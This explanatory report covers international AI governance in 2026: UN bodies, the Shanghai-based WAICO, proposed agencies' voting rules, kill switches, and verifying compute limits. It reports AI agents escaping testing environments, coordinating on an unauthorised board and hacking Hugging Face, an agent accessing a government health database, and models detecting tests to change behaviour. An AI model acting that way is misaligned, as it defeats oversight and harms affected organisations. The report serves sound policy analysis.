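
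## What have governments founded or called for to govern AI?

By late November 2026, governments had created two UN bodies for artificial intelligence (AI): a scientific panel that gives advice and an annual forum for discussion. Thirty-eight states had also signed an agreement to found a separate organisation in Shanghai. None of these bodies appears to have the power to inspect an AI company or stop it from releasing a model. Many governments want an institution that could do more, but so far they have only called for one.

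Governments worry most about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. An incident in July 2026 added to the concern, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of their testing environments. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had built the agents. That September, 128 of the 194 statements governments made to the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier.

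### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly founded both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through one resolution, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. The Panel is supposed to assess the evidence on AI without telling governments which policies to adopt, and military uses are outside its remit.

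The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. Most are AI experts, but they also include Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a list of 40. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

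Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that her government would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian states might influence. The Panel cannot dictate anything, so her objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow the Panel.

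She also complained that the selection was not transparent. This complaint is partly fair, because governments could only accept or reject a list that the Secretary-General had drawn up. Ukraine objected to one name, a Russian expert on AI regulation, and abstained on the whole list of forty. But if governments had picked the experts themselves, they could more easily have filled the Panel with loyal officials.

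The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. Its work on AI agents that month described the attack on Hugging Face. Another brief stresses the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

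The Panel has no right to examine a company's systems, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers choose to share. Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies to work with it. Many of the leading companies are American, so the Panel needs help from firms whose government voted against it.

The Global Dialogue, where states exchange views but cannot adopt binding rules, first met in July 2026. Guterres has mostly praised its attendance, saying that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. He presumably meant discussions outside the UN's regular meetings, because every member could take part when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in 2024. His figure is evidence that more countries are involved, but not that any has changed its policy.

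### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all of them, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories.

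Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members. The 37 states on these two lists include no members of the European Union, nor Britain, India, Japan or the United States.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): aligning technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting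 open-source software. These tasks resemble the work of the nineteenth-century postal and telegraph unions more than that of the IAEA.

The official announcements do not specify WAICO's organs, voting rule, funding or required number of ratifications, and a full text of the agreement is hard to find in English, Chinese or Russian. A strict unanimity rule is unlikely, since Blake and Payton found that such rules were rare in organisations with about forty founders. Whatever the voting rule, China could have great influence if it pays for most of the programmes.

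China's legislature ratified the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation on 6 November 2026, in a decision reprinted in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). According to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first member to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running. He said it would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries.

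WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, so it could become a rival to the UN's own bodies. Guterres does not seem to consider it a rival. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

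Developing countries also have practical reasons to take part. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years and offered an AI-based weather warning system to 30 countries. China made these offers itself, so they do not depend on how WAICO votes.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution

On 21 September 2026, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Asianet Newsable reported its main points. Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should also "explore creating an international institution" that could:

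- set standards;
- enable verification;
- bring states together when AI models cross certain thresholds of capability.

Such an institution would go well beyond the Panel, because verification requires somebody to check what companies are doing. The third function could also be difficult in practice. Suppose states agreed to meet when a model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company that built the model would probably know first, so it would have to report the result or let somebody else run the tests. The call does not specify what the thresholds would be or who would decide that a model had crossed one.

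The word "explore" also commits governments to very little. Still, the call has drawn fairly broad support. The first 18 states to endorse it included Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but neither the United States nor China. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa were also among the 18 and had signed the WAICO agreement too, so they evidently see no need to choose between the two. By November the call had the support of 32 states and the European Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

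### The Security Council and the two AI powers

France used its presidency of the Security Council to organise a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to acquire dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

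Unlike the Panel or the Global Dialogue, the Council could in theory make decisions on AI that bind every state. But the United States and China can each veto such decisions, and they took opposite positions at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Lovelace said in February that the United States would support like-minded countries working together. But it objects to an institution in which other states could limit American companies, and it has already been leaving other international bodies. Its position on seabed mining is similar.

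China says it wants global governance with a wide membership. In July Xi called for humans to keep control of AI, but he objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Since 2022 the United States has cited national security when restricting China's access to advanced computer chips. So China wants governance to include access to technology as well as safety. China gives up little by supporting WAICO, because nothing it has announced would let other members restrict Chinese AI companies.

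The United Kingdom's position is less clear, but it seems more interested in testing models than in founding an organisation. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and has a government institute that tests frontier models. But in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris, partly because it found the text unclear on global governance. It was not among the first 18 states to endorse the Finnish and Norwegian call, though it may have signed later.

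The United States and China have agreed on something narrower. After Trump and Xi met, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

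Under this arrangement, a warning between the two countries might stop one of them from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Neither had to accept majority votes or an independent staff to get the arrangement. But it leaves out other countries that AI incidents affect. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

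### What Guterres asked for in Barbados

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital, on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what it would include:

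- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for every country to put these into practice.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said before the summit that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres likewise spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology rather than a single model for everybody, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A government could therefore support the framework without letting anyone inspect its companies.

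The deadline is also less firm than the headlines suggested. Guterres asked for a finished framework within a year, but at the closing press conference he described the call from Bridgetown as one for states "to begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The WHO negotiations on pathogen sharing have already missed one deadline, even though governments had agreed on the main treaty.

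By then, governments had three appeals to choose from.

| Appeal | Aim | Support by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway | Explore an institution for standards and verification | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Common principles for AI security | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders |
| Guterres's framework | Compatible national systems for testing and oversight | Unclear |

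President Emmanuel Macron of France, who was behind the Paris Call, told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to enter markets. This is the only one of the three appeals with an obvious way to press a company whose own government stays out. An American developer selling in France would have to comply even if the United States never signed anything. The condition would work better if the whole European Union adopted it, because a company could more easily give up the French market alone. The United States might retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do over the shipping emissions rules.

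Smaller states had other priorities in Barbados. Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that they often have no say in rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to switch off a model in an emergency, and thought this should be a condition of buying it. Barbados could write such a condition into its own contracts without waiting for a global agreement, but a company might decline to sell to such a small market. Several small states asking for the same condition would have more bargaining power.

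Many poorer countries also lack the people and computers to test AI or deal with an attack. Gill said high-income countries had about 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries had six. The summit's closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of chips for running AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

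Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing statement names no donors. Berliner Zeitung also found no sign that the United States or China had committed to the summit's appeal, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the two countries. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres plans to advise his successor to pay particular attention to keeping AI under control.

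## How would the proposed AI agencies take decisions?

Researchers have proposed organisations to supervise AI companies and organisations to build advanced AI, but few of the proposals include a voting rule. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues sketched four bodies: one to build scientific agreement about the risks, one to set standards, one to spread access and one to do safety research. In the same year, Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries that regulate AI properly, rather than inspect companies itself.

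Two later proposals have much more detailed rules. One gives every member of its council an equal vote, while the other gives the United States a majority.

### Equal votes and no veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone. A draft treaty on the book's website would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to keep states from building it. Under Article III, each party has one vote in a Conference, which sets policy, oversees the budget and elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council for two-year terms. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

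The ISIA's Executive Council has five permanent and ten elected members, like the UN Security Council, but no member has a veto. A majority can approve a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violation, and two-thirds can appoint or recall the Director-General. If all fifteen members vote, eight can approve an inspection in the United States or China, and the ten elected members can appoint a Director-General even if all five permanent members object.

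The agency can also change its technical limits quickly. These include the amount of computing a developer may use to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic steps, or FLOP, and the size at which a cluster of chips comes under the rules. The Director-General can change these limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it fails to do so within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six could decide.

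No government has to ratify such a change to the limit, whereas the IAEA's 1999 amendment still lacks enough acceptances to take effect. Acting quickly would be useful if somebody found a way to train dangerous models with much less computing, because the old limit would then be too high. But the procedure also gives one official a lot of power. A company might have to stop an expensive training run on the Director-General's order, and would lose a month's work even if the Council then rejected the change.

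Members pay for the ISIA through assessed contributions, on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council sets. They may also make voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping other members, but not for inspections, so a government could not earmark money for inspecting its rival. The agency could still run short of cash, as the UN has, if a large member stopped paying. A low ceiling would reduce that risk, but the other members would have to pay more.

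In 1945 the great powers refused to join the UN without a veto. They might accept the ISIA without one if they all believed that superintelligence would kill their own people whoever built it. A government that expected to control superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage from it would have much more to lose from being outvoted.

### Agencies without a voting rule

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed to meet the agency's standards.

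Belfield does not give the agency a voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a state had failed to comply. The IAEA's Board decides such questions by simple majority and has often preferred to wait. A finding by the AI agency could cut off a country's supply of chips, so governments would probably fight even harder over seats on its board.

He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. Relations between the United States and China are poor, China objects to American limits on chip exports, and the allies fear Chinese spying. Allies would find it easier to agree, but the agency could not inspect China, one of the two leading AI countries.

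The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a body with a much wider membership. The Conference is based in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report. The body would be a UN platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, that could set standards and oversee how countries apply them. It would work by consensus and hold hearings on how it reached major decisions. The report cites a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven recent initiatives on AI governance, and only seven states took part in all of them.

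The preference for consensus is hard to reconcile with the report's plans for emergencies. The report proposes that countries be able to jointly suspend dangerous research, freeze its funding or halt a model's release. If the platform needed consensus for this, the government of the country where the company was based could block it. But the United States and China would be more likely to join a body in which they could block decisions.

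### "Intelsat for AGI" in numbers

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation that would itself build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States initially held a majority of the votes.

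The draft treaty attached to the plan names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10^27 FLOP to train any other model. That is about fifty times Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

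Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, or share of ownership:

- The United States would have 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them.
- All countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members, would share 10 per cent. Half of this would go equally to each country and half by population.
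- The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. In the draft treaty, these include which company builds the AI, what rules the AI must follow, when to release a model, whether a country is in good standing, and any amendment.

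If all 100 points carry votes, a major decision needs 66.7. The United States and the other founders together have:

52 + 15 = 67

They can pass it with a third of a point to spare. If one founder refused, the United States would normally need votes from the other countries.

But the draft treaty does not make clear whether shares without votes still count towards the total. Suppose companies buy all 23 points on sale and these do not count. The total is then 77, and the United States alone has:

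52 / 77 = 67.5 per cent

The draft also leaves unclear whether the 10 reserved points carry votes, and the result depends on which shares count. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but a country can be in good standing without being a member.

| Shares that count | Total | Needed for two-thirds | What the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
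| All except the 10 reserved points | 90 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| All except the 23 points on sale | 77 | 51.3 | Nothing |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 44.7 | Nothing |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever at least 22 of the 100 points do not count. This could easily happen at the start, before the project has sold any of the 23 points. The United States would then have the most control just when the project was choosing a company and deciding what the AI should be like.

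As a second safeguard, the plan also requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need five of the other eight to agree, so any four of them could block a decision. However, the draft treaty omits this safeguard. If the company shares did not count either, the United States could amend the treaty alone. It could also rule that a country was no longer in good standing, which would cut that country off from trade in AI.

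Forethought probably did not intend this, and it warns that the specifics are "almost certainly off-base". Setting the threshold 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share, as Intelsat did, would fix the problem. With 77 votes, the threshold would be about 80 per cent, and the United States would need almost 10 votes beyond its own.

### Why give the United States a majority?

The main reason for giving the United States control of most decisions is that it might not join otherwise. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project by having a real say over only a few decisions. The project can also act faster if the United States runs everything else. Forethought thinks the likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI anyway and other countries have no formal say.

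The United States would get money, skilled staff and a more secure supply of chips in return for accepting limits on major decisions. Its allies could also put pressure on it by threatening to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, to close their markets to American AI or to start a rival project.

Belfield discusses a similar project between the United States, its allies and AI companies, but expects the allies to get less. He thinks consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contributions, as at the IMF, would each risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. So he expects the American government to decide after consulting the others, who could complain or leave. He compares this to the American-led programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs but had limited access to the technology.

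Belfield also doubts that the allies could credibly threaten to go ahead without the United States, because Japan and South Korea depend on it for their defence. Forethought replies, in effect, that the threats need not be very credible because the plan requires so little of the United States. But requiring less of the United States also means protecting everyone else less. The allies would gain most from the plan if they kept the founders' safeguard.

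Forethought accepts that a small group of mostly rich founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". A country of 50 million people that bought no shares would get about 0.06 per cent of the equity. Forethought argues that such an arrangement may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Countries in good standing would also get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

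China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Even if China bought all 23 points on sale, the United States and the other founders could still pass any major decision with their 67 points. China would have to stop training its most advanced models outside the project in return for a minority share. It already has strong AI companies, so it has less reason to accept such a bargain than Intelsat's European members had.

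Forethought recognises that leaving China out could lead to a race or conflict. It still prefers this plan to a UN project, which it thinks would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. The larger training runs it recommends are meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down when necessary. The lead would have to be large for this to help, because a close rival would leave little time for caution.

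### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against creating a new intergovernmental project. He would let one or more companies develop AGI and encourage people, funds and governments around the world to buy their shares. The companies would probably be American. The United States would regulate them but promise not to seize them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

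He suggests that a company might have three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the company might reserve some of the 1,000-vote shares for its founders. Each country's holdings might also have a limit, such as 20 per cent.

A shareholder could control the company with a very small stake. If, for example, there were 999 shares with one vote each and a single share with 1,000 votes, the owner of the single share would have 0.1 per cent of the company and a narrow majority of the votes. A limit of 20 per cent on each country's shares would do little to spread control unless it also applied to votes. Bostrom wants ownership and control to be widely distributed, but how widely control was spread would depend on who got the shares with the most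 votes.

He thinks governments could start sooner with company law, which already works, than with a new treaty. Private investors could fund the company, and rich and influential shareholders would have a reason to resist any government attempt to take it over. Foreign governments that owned shares might also be less desperate to build a rival.

People without savings cannot buy shares, and the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies to this objection that a purely American project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans. The difference is small, both arrangements are very unequal, and the comparison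 does not show that shareholding is fairer than a project in which many governments have votes.

Bostrom concedes that a joint project between governments might seem more legitimate than an American company. It might also give other countries more money, because the United States would tax the company's profits. China might be readier to close its own projects for an intergovernmental one, although he thinks it is unlikely to do so in either case at present. Shareholders in the company would have less control than their votes suggest, because the American government could still stop the company from developing or releasing a model.

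### Vetoes built into the hardware

A government could ignore a vote and take over the data centres it hosts. Some proposals would therefore give other countries a way to switch off the chips or lock the model.

Under Forethought's plan, half the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

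The plan does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, New Zealand could veto the whole project, whatever its share of the votes. Belfield describes a similar arrangement in which chips would start a training run only after every party approved it. This would protect each country from the others, but could cause the same problems as ITER's requirement that all partners agree on the budget.

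Bostrom suggests a way to avoid this. Several countries would each hold a secret key for sending regular approval messages, and the data centres would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. For example, with nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the work. This would let the partners resist a takeover without giving each of them a veto. The system would have to work even if the host government controlled the buildings and tried to bypass the system.

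### What would happen to a state that refused?

| Proposal | Checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ISIA | Chip tracking and challenge inspections | Sanctions that the Council recommends |
| Belfield's agency | Remote monitoring first, then visits to the largest data centres | No large imports of the most advanced chips |
| Forethought's project | Oversight of large training runs outside the project | Exclusion from AI trade and shared profits |
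| World Internet Conference's platform | Joint tests and reviews of compliance | Damage to the country's reputation |
| Bostrom's companies | National regulators | Penalties under national law; fewer rights to buy voting shares |

A suspected state could stop a challenge inspection more easily at the ISIA than at the OPCW. On a board of fifteen, it would need twelve members to vote no under the OPCW's three-quarters rule, but only eight under the ISIA's.

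According to the notes to Article XI of the ISIA draft, its Executive Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The United States and China would have no veto over inspections, but each could still veto binding sanctions against itself in the Security Council, a veto that Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

A ban on chip exports would not need the Security Council. Belfield points out that the most advanced chips depend on companies in a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. New chips also become outdated quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. But the agency's members could not impose the ban by majority vote unless the chip-making states cooperated, and those states could impose it without the agency. Belfield acknowledges that the ban would encourage smuggling and push other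 countries to develop their own chips.

The ISIA draft sets stricter rules for leaving than the NPT does. Under Article XV, a departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it after it leaves if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. A state that left to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips, so the rule would work only if other states were willing to enforce it.

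## How far do the older organisations predict what an AI agency could do?

The older organisations are a fairly good guide to how governments would bargain over an AI agency, because it would face the same rivalries and the same reluctance to let foreign inspectors in. They are a poorer guide to what the inspectors could find, because an IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium, but nobody has a reliable way to measure everything an AI model can do.

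*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Chesterman, and Law and Ho, argue that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Hausenloy and Dennis add that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that private companies play a leading part in it. Bodini points out that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. (The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 despite that agreement, so shared alarm may not be enough.) Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it helps to know in advance that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

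### What could inspectors inspect?

The IAEA's accounts rest on physical measurement. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI capability has no equivalent. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but cannot prove that it is unable to. Some models also detect tests, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in research Rost cites, and change their behaviour.

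Copying is another problem. Stolen plutonium should show up as a gap in the owner's accounts, but copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, leaves the original in place. Companies also publish the weights of some models, so anyone can run and alter those models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That model's weights were not public, so Gomes doubts that a ban on publishing weights would solve the problem.

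Gomes and Belfield both give the usual reply, which is to inspect the hardware. Companies train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' job into three tasks: stop known data centres from breaking the rules, track new chips from the factory, and find chips that are already hidden. They think the first two are manageable. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

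Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre with 10,000 of these uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment visible in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

Whether a hidden data centre matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training a model with more than 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. So 10,000 of them would do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the middle limit in:

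10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10^27, because a cheat would need a very large data centre to reach it in a useful time. They would be little help with a limit of 10^24, which a cheat could pass in a month with equipment that looks like a hospital's.

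These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. Smuggling adds to the problem. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a data centre that satellites could easily miss.

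The limit would also have to fall over time. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given AI capability requires. An agency could try to restrict research on such algorithms, but this research often requires few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers produced about half the innovations in two leading models of 2024 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The paper lists 28 ways to check on the research itself, including code reviews, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, but says that some are not ready to use.

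### Which checks are ready?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of check, each of which might eventually be enough to verify an agreement on its own. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal and secretive. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around these until researchers have made much more progress.

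*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines these three assessments.

| Method | State of the research |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Reveal most data centres above 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | 95 per cent accurate with cooperative operators; nobody has systematically tested it against cheats |
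| Devices that intercept data between chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Tamper-proof counters inside chips | No working prototype |

Recent work is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip to check declared workloads, including cases where somebody hid training inside work declared as serving users. Neither is close to a device that China would trust and the United States would allow in an American data centre.

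An AI agency founded today would therefore have roughly the opposite weakness to the IAEA's before 1991, when its inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared plants. It could find most large data centres that nobody had tried to conceal, but would struggle to confirm what the declared ones were being used for.

### Could an agency keep up with AI?

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953. Governments founded it in 1957, and its Board did not adopt safeguards rules until 1961. Inspections under those rules began soon afterwards, about eight years after the proposal.

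AI can change a great deal in less than half that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model fails half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as much as its tests can reliably measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) finds that a stricter version of this measure doubles about every four months. If that rate continued for two years, 16 hours would become about 1,000, or six months of full-time work. These tests do not measure danger directly, and the trend may slow. But two years would be quick for a treaty. WHO members took three to adopt a pandemic agreement, and did so without its central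 part.

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, proposes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that states agree in stages, first signing a general convention and then adding protocols as they reach agreement. Huang also points to the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a government that departs from a technical standard must notify the organisation. This works for aviation because one country's unusual runway markings do little harm elsewhere, but if one country departed from a limit on training AI, the others might abandon the limit too.

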